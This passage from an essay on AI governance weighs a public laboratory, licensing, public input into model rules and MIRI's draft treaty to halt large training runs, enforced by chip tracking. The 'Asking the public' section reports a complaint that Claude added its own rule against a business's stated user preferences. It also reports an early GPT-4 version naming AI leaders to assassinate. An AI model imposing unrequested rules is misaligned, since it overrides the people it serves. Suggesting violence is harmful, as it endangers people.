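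It would be very expensive. Belfield expects that by 2030 a frontier training run could need hundreds of billions of dollars and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Others have proposed an international laboratory only for safety research, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN's budget is somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year, but an AI laboratory on that budget would still have to ask the companies for their models.

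The most serious objection to having a single laboratory is that it would have no rivals. In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that there should not be a single Western project to build human-level AI, largely because it would concentrate so much power. With several developers, an official who tried to misuse one company's AI would face other companies with similar systems.

A public laboratory would also have to judge its own work unless governments created a separate regulator. The United States made that mistake with nuclear power when it had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate reactors. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A laboratory run jointly by allied countries would give their citizens more say, but people elsewhere would have no more than they have now.

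### A licence that the state can refuse

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he favoured an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Belfield describes how licensing could develop in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs and later submit a safety case for each. Eventually they might need approval both to begin training and to release the resulting model. A developer that refused could lose the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

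Licensing would answer the objection about consent better than anything the companies could do themselves, because officials who answer to voters would set the acceptable level of risk. It would also directly address the dangerous valley, since a regulator could block a release that benefited the developer but not society. The cost is affordable, judging by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which spends roughly $1 billion a year and gets most of that from industry fees.

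Large companies may welcome licences because small competitors can't afford the paperwork. Requiring licences only above a certain level of computing power would spare most start-ups, although they might need one just as they began to compete. Companies will also try to shape the rules. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill, which later leaked. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's view that it would have overridden parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. Mowshowitz himself thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

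Still, a president who can stop any model at will is also dangerous, because he could punish a company for criticising him. The government can already stop a model without a licensing law, as its June order to suspend Fable 5 shows. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* describes that order as an export-control directive. A licensing law could be less arbitrary if it required the government to publish its standard and give written reasons, and let companies appeal to a court.

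### Asking the public

Someone also has to decide how a model should behave. Guest and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to avoid harm. When a tester pretended to be an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. Almost everyone would forbid that, but people disagree about other cases. Soha reports that Jake Kozloski, who runs an AI matchmaking company, complained that Claude had added its own rule to ignore users' preferences about skin colour. Many people would approve of the rule but might not want a model to impose it on a business that had asked for something else.

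In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Roughly half of the ideas they favoured matched Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and was about as capable. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and changed some of its rules as a result.

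These exercises are cheap, and they show that ordinary people can write usable rules. But the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Governments can also ignore what citizens propose. France brought together 150 randomly chosen citizens in 2019 to propose climate policies, at a cost of over €5 million. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", then rejected three immediately, and his government weakened others.

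The public could also help set the acceptable level of risk. A panel might decide, for example, what chance of a catastrophe would be worth accepting to get new medicines ten years sooner. Its members would need some idea of how likely a catastrophe was, and experts disagree enormously about that. The panel could still set the maximum risk and leave a regulator to decide whether a developer had shown that its model was below it.

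### Agreeing to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, thinks that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty centred on the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Governments would monitor smaller runs and track AI chips.

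Belfield describes methods that could help enforce such a treaty, although he proposes them for regulating AI, not halting it. States could register advanced chips, inspect data centres and send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared training run.

A halt is worth almost any sacrifice if MIRI is right about the danger, but if it is wrong, people would lose medicines and other benefits for as long as the treaty lasted. A halt would do more than the other alternatives to stop anyone from using superhuman AI to take power, because nobody would have it. But the treaty would give governments intrusive powers over computing, and a state that cheated successfully might gain a decisive lead.

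The limit would also weaken as methods improved. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 calculations would match today's runs of 10^26 after about four and a half years. Progress would probably be slower under a halt, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but the treaty would still have to lower its limit or also restrict research. MIRI's draft restricts some research, but research would be much harder to monitor than data centres.
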